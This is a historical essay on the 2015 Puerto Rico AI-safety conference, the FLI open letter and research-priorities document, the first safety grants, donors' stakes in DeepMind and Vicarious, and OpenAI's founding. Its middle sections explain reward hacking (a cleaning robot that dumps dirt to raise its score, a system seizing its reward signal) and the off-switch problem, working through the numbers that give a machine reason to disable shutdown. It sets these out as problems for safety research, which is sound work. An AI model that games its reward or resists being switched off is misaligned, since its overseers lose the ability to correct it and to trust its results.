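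There is stronger evidence that academics and risk researchers recruited the companies. Tegmark and his friends chose the goal in March 2014 and then looked for AI leaders. The Future of Humanity Institute said it had helped organise the conference and write its technical agenda. Its director, Bostrom, openly described recruiting companies as part of the plan. In *The Road Ahead*, he called for mutual trust between AI developers and safety researchers, for the training of "hirable safety experts", and for enough awareness of risk that serious AI projects would want to hire them. He named DeepMind and Vicarious among the places where such research could happen over the next two years. He also proposed developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and reassured developers that this was compatible with commercial rewards along the way. He would not have needed to persuade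 companies of any of this if they had been running the campaign.

The companies also had no common message to promote. George, the only speaker from an AI company whose slides are public, argued against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Larry Page, who ran Google at the time, was not worried either. Tegmark describes a party in July 2015 at which Page argued with Musk, defending digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution. One of Page's main concerns was that "AI paranoia" would delay digital life. Google is unlikely to have been spreading fear of AI as a company strategy while its chief executive complained about that fear.

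The companies may still have influenced what the conference left out. FLI seems to have published no account of which committee members proposed which speakers or sessions, so the five seats could have given the companies considerable power or very little. The invitation list leaned towards people willing to work with industry, and a conference that needed Google's cooperation was unlikely to discuss whether companies should be building general AI at all. Russell came closest when he warned about an arms race, but he did not propose slowing it down.

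The word "recruited" also fits some company participants better than others. Legg had studied theoretical models of superintelligent machines as a doctoral student in Switzerland before he co-founded DeepMind, so he did not need FLI to introduce him to the subject. Two other participants, Musk and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, went on from the San Juan conference to help found OpenAI later in 2015.

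## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

On 11 January 2015, six days after the last session in San Juan, FLI released a four-paragraph letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, Cambridge's existential-risk centre. The signatories asked only for more research on making AI robust and beneficial.

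Most of the letter is about progress and its benefits. The signatories list recent successes such as speech recognition, machine translation and driverless cars, and write that an end to disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". They recommend "expanded research" and state its aim: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The research would draw on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science.

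The phrase "potential pitfalls" is the closest the letter comes to a warning. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or people losing control of machines, and it does not call for a pause, a licence or a new law. The words "risk" and "danger" do not appear. Russell had argued in San Juan that small improvements to a usable system are worth billions, and had called the result an arms race. The letter makes the same observation but describes the rising investment as a "virtuous cycle".

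Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on 11 January 2015, eleven months before the founding of OpenAI, and newspapers covered it the next day. FLI's current web page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists 11,251 signatures and gives a misleading publication date of 28 October 2015, only weeks before OpenAI's founding. That date may come from a later revision of the page.

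### Drafters and commenters

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted the research-priorities document that was attached to the letter and shared its title. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and before that at Google and Intel. The drafters credit Janos Kramar, an FLI researcher, and Richard Mallah, an FLI member who worked for a software company, with "major input".

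The drafters also thank 17 people by name for comments. Twelve were academics, including Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI, the society behind the 2009 panel, and Francesca Rossi, president of its sister conference, IJCAI. Three worked for AI companies: Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of Vicarious and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The other two were James Manyika of McKinsey and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. Nobody has published the comments, so it is unclear whether the company researchers softened the text, but FLI had wanted a mild tone before any of them joined.

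The research priorities document seems to have been written before the open letter. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), says that people at the conference contributed to the document and that it was "the basis for an open letter". The first half of the letter repeats the document's opening almost word for word. A blog post that week from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, also describes the priorities as a result of the conference. Two professors and a researcher at a risk institute therefore wrote the document, and company researchers advised them.

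### Verification, validity, security and control

The drafters divide their topics into short-term and long-term research, and the short-term part is longer. They begin it with jobs and law, asking in what order machines will take over various occupations, who is liable when a driverless car crashes, and whether anyone could define and enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. They also treat regulation, which the letter does not mention, as a subject for study. They mention law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a federal robotics commission in the United States, without endorsing it. Their criteria for judging a policy include whether it can reduce risk and whether it can avoid stifling desirable technology.

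The computer science section covers four ways in which an AI system may fail, each with its own kind of research.

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Such a proof shows that if the environment meets assumptions *φ*, the system's behaviour meets requirements *ψ*. Programmers had already proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched an exact description of what it should do. AI is harder to verify because designers only partly know the environment in which a robot will work, and because a system that learns keeps changing.

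Learning theory does offer some guarantees, but the drafters point out that they demand unrealistic amounts of data. One standard result concerns a program that chooses, from *H* possible rules, a rule that fits all its training examples. To be sure with probability 1 − *δ* that the rule will err in at most a share *ε* of new cases, the guarantee requires about *m* examples, where

*m* = (ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

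A rule with a million yes-or-no settings has 2^1,000,000 possible forms. If *ε* and *δ* are both one in a thousand, *m* is about 693 million. Even then the guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind as the training examples.

The question of validity, "Did I build the right system?", arises because a system can meet its formal requirements and still do something nobody wanted. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own dirt container, will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

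Suppose a cleaning robot scores one point for each gram of dirt it collects, and the floor has 100 grams on it. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 100. A robot that collects the dirt ten times, dumping it back on the floor in between, scores 1,000 and leaves the floor no cleaner. A proof that the second robot maximises dirt collected would be correct, so verification cannot reveal the mistake, which is that the designer should have asked for a clean floor. But no one can prove that a requirement is the right one, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

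Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders. It overlaps with verification, since attackers often enter through bugs that a proof would have ruled out. Control concerns fixing a system after verification, validity and security have failed ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives vehicles and weapons as short-term examples and calls for research on handing control between a machine and a person, which the 2009 panel had also wanted.

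### The long-term versions

The second part covers the same four problems for systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself. To prove that a successor reasoning by the same rules will reach only true conclusions, a machine would have to prove that its own rules are reliable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency. This obstacle stands in the way of the proof of stable values that Yudkowsky had wanted, and the drafters did not know whether anyone could get round it.

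Validity becomes the problem of giving a machine human values. The drafters doubt that anyone could write them all down. Translating the whole law literally into a machine's goals was far beyond anyone's ability, and the result would still be unsatisfactory because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly. A very capable system trained by reward might take control of the reward signal and neglect the work that its designers meant to encourage.

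The most promising suggestion in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had described in San Juan. The paper cites two earlier papers on the method, including one from 2000 by Russell and Andrew Ng. Ng, now among the best-known critics of concern about AI risk, helped invent a method that people with that concern hoped would reduce the risk.

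For long-term security, the drafters propose confining systems in "containers", and cite Roman Yampolskiy's paper from the Chalmers symposium. For control, they start from Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that a machine pursuing almost any task has reason to avoid being switched off. They want systems that lack this tendency, and call such systems "corrigible".

A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if its operators switch it off first, which has a 20% chance of happening. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, while disabling it is worth 10. If the designers also award 10 points for being switched off, both choices are worth 10, and the machine has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working. If the award were 11 points, the machine would try to get itself switched off. The drafters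 wrote that work on this problem "appears tractable and useful" but did not claim to have a solution.

Researchers who stated their fears more openly fitted their work into this programme. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda about human survival, describes many of its research directions as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015.

### The insurance argument

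The case for starting long-term research early takes up two paragraphs of the document. If efforts to build very capable AI have a "non-negligible" chance of success, the drafters argue, a modest investment in making it safe is worthwhile, just as home insurance is worthwhile although most houses never burn down. They give no figures or formula, but the reasoning amounts to a simple inequality. If research costs *C*, the probability of harm is *p*, the loss would be *L*, and the research removes a share *r* of the risk, then it is worthwhile when

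*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Research is more like a smoke alarm than an insurance policy, which pays out after a fire but does nothing to prevent one. If a $300,000 house has a 1% chance of burning down during the alarm's life, and the alarm removes a third of that risk, the alarm is worth 0.01 × $300,000 × ⅓ = $1,000, far more than it costs.

For AI, suppose the loss is $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, and the research costs $10 million, the sum Elon Musk promised FLI that month. The table shows how much of the risk the research would have to remove.

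| Probability of harm (*p*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Share of risk that $10 million must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | All of it |

The last row uses the probability that Ng worked out for the Senate in 2023. At that probability, the research breaks even only if it removes the danger entirely, though extinction would destroy more than one year's output.

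The drafters' version omits a step because it compares the fire to success in building very capable AI, which is not in itself a disaster. The probability of harm is the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then does great damage. Someone who puts these at 50% and 2% gets 1%, the first row of the table, while someone who puts them at 50% and one in five million gets the last row. Although both agree with the drafters that success is a real possibility, they disagree completely about the research.

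A more general objection is that the inequality can justify paying to prevent almost any catastrophe that anyone can describe, however improbable. Nobody knows how large *L* is. If humanity's whole future is worth a billion times one year's output, then a one-in-a-million-billion chance of losing it is still an expected loss of $100 million. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. With probabilities so small, nobody could tell whether research lowers the risk or raises it, for instance by helping developers build powerful AI sooner.

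The best reply is that the case for AI research does not depend on an enormous loss or a tiny probability. The table caps the loss at one year's output. Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited authors implies a mean chance of existential catastrophe of about 2.3% if high-level machine intelligence arrives, even when every missing reply counts as zero. If the chance of its arrival is 50%, the overall risk is again about 1%, and people do buy insurance against risks of that size. The drafters keep their argument within this range by using the words "modest" and "non-negligible".

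The reply holds only if the estimates deserve some trust. As evidence that the chance of success is not negligible, the drafters cite failed predictions: Rutherford's remark about atomic energy, and the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley calling interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Such cases are a reason to distrust confident denials, but they don't show how likely success is. There is even less evidence about *r*. If Henry Kautz was right in Beijing that nobody can predict AI's effects, early research may address the wrong danger and remove very little risk. A project that passes the test is also only better than doing nothing with the money, and other uses might do more good.

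### What the ellipsis removed

At the end of the section on long-term control, the drafters quote the 2009 panel, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but supported more research. An ellipsis between the two points omits the rest of the first sentence in AAAI's interim report, which said the panel was also sceptical about the Singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

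The missing words concern the section's main subject. A reader learns that leading researchers had doubted an intelligence explosion, but not that they had also doubted a large-scale loss of control. The quotation also stops just before the subgroup's proposal to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely. These omissions make the panel look more supportive than it was, which suits the drafters' description of their document as "a natural continuation" of its work.

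The cut may have been meant to save space. The document kept the word "skepticism", marked the cut with an ellipsis and gave the reference. Horvitz and Selman, who had written the original sentence, both commented on the document and signed the letter. The ellipsis was still there when AAAI's magazine published the document at the end of 2015, so Horvitz and Selman either missed it or did not mind. There is no sign that any company wanted the cut. It helped the people who hoped the profession would take loss of control seriously, mainly academics and FLI.

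### The first 112 names

The same issue of the magazine reprinted the letter with the names of its first 112 signatories. At least 28 of them, a quarter, worked for companies that developed AI. Fifteen worked for Google, including DeepMind, counting Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. Google's share was about the same as at the conference. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and researchers or executives at Microsoft, IBM and Vicarious.

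The magazine's editor wrote that the names were in order of signing, but the top of the list looks more deliberate. Russell comes first, followed by the president of AAAI, the two chairs of the 2009 panel and the president of IJCAI. Hawking and Musk come much further down. Whoever arranged the names was evidently addressing AI researchers, who would recognise the first five.

Eight of the 25 people listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* were among these early signatories: Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Bart Selman. Only Horvitz worked for an AI company at the time. Etzioni, Horvitz and Mackworth are not on FLI's list of conference participants, so the letter reached beyond those who attended the San Juan conference. David McAllester, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun are missing from the early signatories,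 though they may have signed later. Four people who had criticised or replied to the panel (Itamar Arel, Bill Hibbard, Vernor Vinge and Wendell Wallach) signed the letter, as did the panel's chairs.

FLI's own list of prominent signatories ends with Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips are used to train AI. Nothing in the letter would have reduced demand for those chips. Huang is not among the 112 signatories the magazine listed, which suggests that he signed after the first wave.

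The letter's later signature totals are a poor guide to expert opinion. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* reported that anyone could sign, and by the time the magazine went to press the nearly 7,000 signatories included film-makers, students and health workers.

### What a signature shows

Several signatories said soon afterwards that they were not afraid of superintelligence. Selman, the most direct of them, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that AI taking over was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should study runaway self-improvement, much as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. He was more concerned about systems that reach their goals in unexpected ways, such as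 a lender's program that breaks privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data.

Selman's reason was that more computing power often helps little. If each extra variable in a problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables. He also suspected that fundamental barriers might keep machines from becoming great programmers or mathematicians. That suspicion has not held up, since AI systems now write most kinds of software and prove new theorems.

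Selman's remarks seem to conflict with his talk in San Juan, where he had reported a change in sentiment among AI researchers since 2009. The two are compatible if researchers had mainly changed their minds about how fast AI was advancing and how soon safety research should begin. He may also have chosen his words for different audiences, since he told the magazine that the letter was partly an attempt to calm the public.

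Three signatories went further. In March 2015, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported LeCun's view that human-level AI was a very difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence irrelevant for the foreseeable future. Dileep George said the field was "a long way away" from anything that should concern the public. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said researchers worried that fear-mongering could put off investors and students, and might lead "crazy people" to attack scientists. LeCun and George worked for AI companies and used their publicity to play down the danger.

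Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who had also signed the letter, later called Musk's warnings "alarmist" in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He was not too worried about superintelligence because a healthy research community was doing the work on safeguards that the letter had asked for, and he expected it to succeed in time.

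A signature is good evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would have been unlikely to sign. To use invented percentages, suppose that 20% of AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that 95% of them would sign this letter if asked, compared with 85% of the rest. A signature would then raise the probability that a researcher takes the risk seriously from 20% to only about 22%. If a different letter named extinction, and 70% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others would sign it, a signature would raise the probability to 78%. The 2015 letter's mild wording attracted many signatures but made each one weaker evidence of concern about existential risk. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that did name extinction, and their signatures on it were far stronger evidence of their views.

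The eight former panellists did not need to change their minds to sign the letter, even if they had agreed with the whole interim report, because the panel had already favoured research on verification. Research that the panel had recommended in passing now had the public support of the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI and of senior people at the largest AI companies.

By signing the letter, the companies promised no money, accepted no restrictions and endorsed a text that was enthusiastic about their technology. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence either that they feared AI or that they planned to make others fear it.

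### The headlines

Journalists often described the letter in more alarming terms than it used. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* reported a promise that the signatories had not made, since they had asked for more research. It quoted the letter accurately in places but also repeated Hawking's warning from the month before that AI could end the human race. On the technology site CNET, Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015) described a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. Silicon Republic illustrated *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending* (2015) with a Terminator robot.

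Some coverage was closer to the letter's text. The Independent reported a call for research and quoted the letter's main sentences, although its headline also mentioned dangers. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, written by a signatory, pointed out that nobody was calling for a ban. But it also described a call for "responsible oversight" that the letter does not contain.

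The fiercest criticism of the coverage came from Popular Science, whose writer accused journalists of lying to their readers. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told him she was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence. FLI had wanted to show AI researchers as responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Days later, after Musk had announced his $10 million gift and spoken of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover, the writer added a correction conceding that he had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence.

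Reporters could also have found some support for a darker story in the attached document, which quotes Horvitz's memo for Stanford on the possibility of superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". Those were the most alarming words in either the letter or the document. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was describing other people's concerns and had said he did not expect them to come true.

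Despite the mild wording, critics had called the research agenda "anti-AI" by the time the document appeared in AAAI's magazine. Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest" that label in a new conclusion. In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark answered criticism from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, writing on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that managing the effects of a powerful technology "is not Luddism, but common sense". FLI published a much less cautious letter in March 2023, accusing AI laboratories of an "out-of-control race", as *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* recounts.

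## Who paid for the research, and their stakes in AI companies

Elon Musk promised $10 million for safety research on 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter appeared. No AI company is known to have been a major funder of academic work on existential risk before 2016. People who had become rich through technology paid for much of it, and several of them owned shares in AI companies.

### The institutes and their first backers

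Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, five years before DeepMind was founded. It began within the research school endowed by James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and consulting about computing. Later donors included technology investors, among them Alexander Tamas. At the time of the Puerto Rico conference, Daniel Dewey's post at FHI was named after Tamas.

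The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Tallinn gave CSER early funding and helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. He had also invested in DeepMind, so two of the three institutes had a co-founder who had held shares in a leading AI company.

The campaigners had received money from the technology industry earlier. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the investment firm Founders Fund, began giving to the Singularity Institute in 2006 and supported its summits. An invitation to the 2009 summit prompted David Chalmers to write his paper on the intelligence explosion, so Thiel's money indirectly helped bring that argument into academic philosophy.

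FHI and MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Musk's gift equalled about five years of their combined budgets.

### How FLI gave away the first grants

Musk presented his gift as a response to academic opinion: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (quoted in Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). He had spoken at the conference, so he was not just reacting to a letter he had read.

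The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first said that the best ideas would win "regardless of whether they come from academia, industry or elsewhere", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that month in *Artificial intelligence research call*. The formal call for proposals was narrower, limiting the money to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions, according to FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Work that only made AI more capable was ineligible. FLI wanted projects that would otherwise go unfunded, and gave priority to those that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its existing abilities.

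FLI chose the sixteen reviewers. A panel that FLI had assembled screened short proposals in March. Outside experts then reviewed full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them in late June.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the panel as an adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. At the time, Amodei worked at Baidu, where Andrew Ng led research. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. An employee of an AI company therefore had some influence over the results, although he took part on behalf of a charity and nothing suggests that Baidu was involved.

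Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to this round because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly over three years, which made short projects hard to fund. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains the decision, also discloses personal ties. Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of one GiveWell analyst involved in the decision, and MIRI's director shared a house with two others.

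### Thirty-seven awards

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. FLI made 37 awards. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives their total as $7.1 million, while a later FLI web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. The table groups the awards by topic, though several projects could fit under more than one heading.

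| Topic | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, verification and security | 12 | $1,885,000 | 28% |
| Human values, machine ethics and control | 12 | $1,947,000 | 29% |
| Policy, law, economics and forecasting | 9 | $2,424,000 | 36% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $449,000 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,705,000 | 100% |

More than half the money went to computer science, roughly as FLI had planned. The policy total is high because of a single $1.5 million award for a research centre under Bostrom.

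No company received a grant. Bostrom's centre received 22% of the money, and 28 other awards to people at universities accounted for 64%. Another 9% went to five projects at MIRI and other organisations concerned with existential risk or effective altruism. The remaining 5% went to a Swiss AI laboratory and to two researchers working through Theiss Research, a non-profit that administers grants.

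The winners included five members of the 2008–09 AAAI panel, who together received about $825,000: Tom Dietterich, David Parkes, Bart Selman, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. At least 14 of the 37 winners had been on the guest list or in the group photograph at the Puerto Rico conference, and they received 53% of the money. Stuart Russell, who had helped plan the conference and draft the research priorities, won the largest project grant, $342,727. The same people often defined the subject, attended its first big meeting and received its first big grants, though in a field this small the organisers would naturally have invited many of the strongest applicants.

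### What the money produced

Russell's grant was for research on getting machines to share human values. In 2016 his group at Berkeley, partly funded by FLI, published a partial answer to the off-switch problem that the research-priorities document had left open. It proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its user and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the machine waits, and the user allows good plans but switches it off before bad ones, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. That reason weakens if the user often makes mistakes, and disappears if the machine becomes certain of what the user wants.

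AI Impacts, then a project at MIRI, received $49,310. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), this and $8,700 from FHI were enough to fund a part-time researcher until September 2016. The group later ran the largest surveys of AI researchers' expectations about human-level AI.

Two of the smaller awards went to researchers who later worked at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, a method that helped turn those models into products people would pay for. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted. Long Ouyang received $99,750 to study programs that work out what a user means from a few examples. Their later work can't be credited to the grants or the donors, but it shows how hard it is to separate research on making AI do what people want from research on making it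 useful.

By 2017 the recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were calling their work safety research when they would have done it anyway. It was also surprised by how little many projects cost. Average budgets were around $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

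The grants were small, so senior professors are unlikely to have changed their views to get them. The relabelling is a better reason for caution. Once money was available for AI safety, a professor's interest in the subject became weaker evidence of concern. This applies to almost everything academics wrote about it after the call for proposals in January 2015.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

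Four of these funders had invested in DeepMind or in Vicarious, a smaller company whose co-founder Dileep George spoke in Puerto Rico.

| Donor | Stakes in AI companies | When acquired | First known sign of concern about AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel, personally and through Founders Fund | DeepMind and Vicarious | From 2010–11 | Gifts to the Singularity Institute from 2006 |
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind (about 1%) and two others | DeepMind: after its first funding round and before January 2014 | 2009, when he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's work |
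| Elon Musk | DeepMind and Vicarious | DeepMind: before January 2014; Vicarious: March 2014 | Public warnings from mid-2014 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Vicarious | From 2011 | Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 |

Tallinn's case is the best documented. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he had missed the company's first funding round, but his fund joined the second and third and "ended up with about 1% stake". Press reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind range from $400 million to $650 million, so that stake would have been worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million.

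Jaan Tallinn says he invested in AI companies because he was worried about AI. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he explains that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" and so steer companies towards safety. His money displaces other investors' money only if a company has more willing investors than it needs. Otherwise, it gives the company extra money to build AI.

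DeepMind seems to have been short of investors, at least by the end of 2013. Thiel could not or would not supply the capital it needed, according to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was spending half his time looking for money in California. Tallinn's investment may therefore have sped up the work he feared. Tallinn now thinks the strategy failed, and complains that people who are worried in private try in public to avoid any steps to address the problem.

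Musk, by contrast, said he bought shares in DeepMind to stay informed about AI's progress, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). He had said much the same on American television in June 2014, adding that he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. He invested before he warned the public, as critics of the industry would expect. But by then his warnings could have raised the value only of his stake in Vicarious, because he and DeepMind's other investors had already sold their shares when Google bought the company in January 2014.

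Thiel's motives are harder to establish. The Singularity Institute's summits attracted people who hoped for superintelligence as well as people who feared it, so his gifts do not show which group he belonged to. Hassabis and Shane Legg approached him for money around the 2010 summit, so an event run by campaigners on AI risk helped DeepMind find one of its first investors. Thiel's reported doubts about the company were commercial. He compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to a review of Mallaby's book in the newsletter AI Book Review.

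Of the funders, Moskovitz best fits the idea that commercial interests came first. His investment vehicle, Good Ventures, led a $15 million funding round for Vicarious in August 2012, well before Open Philanthropy adopted AI risk as a priority. He also held a large stake in Facebook, which had its own AI laboratory. But the order of events is the only evidence for a commercial motive, and a $1.2 million research grant could hardly have affected Facebook's value.

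### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind, the press reported that it had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the company's technology. The founders also secured some independence and kept their headquarters in London. Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google to accept an ethics and safety board, according to a review of Mallaby's history posted on the forum LessWrong.

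The condition is evidence that the founders' concern was sincere. They asked for it in private negotiations, where it could only make their company less attractive to a buyer, and they did not need it to frighten the public. A promise of oversight has some publicity value, but Google made little use of it and did not publish the board members' names.

The board achieved very little. Later histories of DeepMind describe a single meeting, which Musk attended, in 2015 at the headquarters of his rocket company, SpaceX. Within months he had helped to found OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind.

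### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its staff as a start-up might.

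The email combines fear of AI with a plan to build it. These are consistent if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI and that he would develop it better than Google. The first claim is doubtful, because he was about to make the race harder to stop by adding another competitor. The second was convenient for him, and Google's staff could have said the same about OpenAI.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, with the mission of creating the first general AI. He suggested separating researchers' pay from their work to avoid conflicts of interest. He also suggested delaying a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. He could then present the letter as coming from someone who was building AI and had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs for safety". Musk replied, "Agree on all". The Decoder reports the exchange.

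Of the documents from this period, these emails come closest to what critics now allege. Two founders of a future frontier lab were timing a call for regulation to suit the lab's launch. The emails do not show that they invented the danger or wanted rules that would hurt Google. Altman may have thought that people would listen more to someone building AI. But he clearly saw that his position on safety and his new lab could help each other.

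In the complaint for his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said he became alarmed when Google moved to buy DeepMind. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reports that he turned to Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, for help. According to passages of the complaint reprinted in HackerNoon's *Musk*, he tried to stop the sale, failed, and then held dinners to discuss how to counter Google and promote AI safety. The complaint also says he raised the subject with President Obama in 2015.

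At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had once called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). If Musk meant the quarrel that Max Tegmark witnessed in July 2015, it came too late to be the cause, because Musk had already accepted Altman's plan on 24 June. Musk and Page may well have argued about it before.

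The choice to make OpenAI a non-profit was also in some doubt before its founding. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about emails from that time, in which he had considered whether a standard for-profit company would be better. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore does not settle which side was right about OpenAI's purpose.

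Concern about AI risk may have helped to create both DeepMind and OpenAI. In an interview with Mounk, Mallaby says that Hassabis and Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, met at a lecture on safety. The concern came before either company had a product to advertise, but once the companies existed, their founders had a financial or competitive interest in how the public and governments responded to it.

### Did the donors' wealth shape the field?

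Critics can reasonably argue that the funders influenced the research. Musk and Open Philanthropy supplied all the money for the first large grant programme, and an adviser to one of them helped select the projects. The effects reached public funding too. Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include language similar to FLI's in a call for research. An official had contacted him partly because of the open letter.

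Donors can also shape a field by what they don't fund. Most of the grants were for making advanced AI safe, a goal that AI investors can readily support, and none was for a campaign to stop companies from building it. FLI did ask Bostrom's planned centre to consider mandatory regulation and the monitoring of individual projects, but it kept the research-priorities document's criterion that a good policy should not stifle desirable technology.

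Open Philanthropy saw some risk that work on AI safety would lead to counterproductive regulation, but expected its grant to reduce that risk overall, according to reasoning GiveWell published in August 2015. A donor who wanted to use fear to obtain burdensome rules would have hoped for the opposite. The statement fits a preference for light regulation, which would have suited technology investors, though many economists and AI researchers who held no such investments shared that preference.

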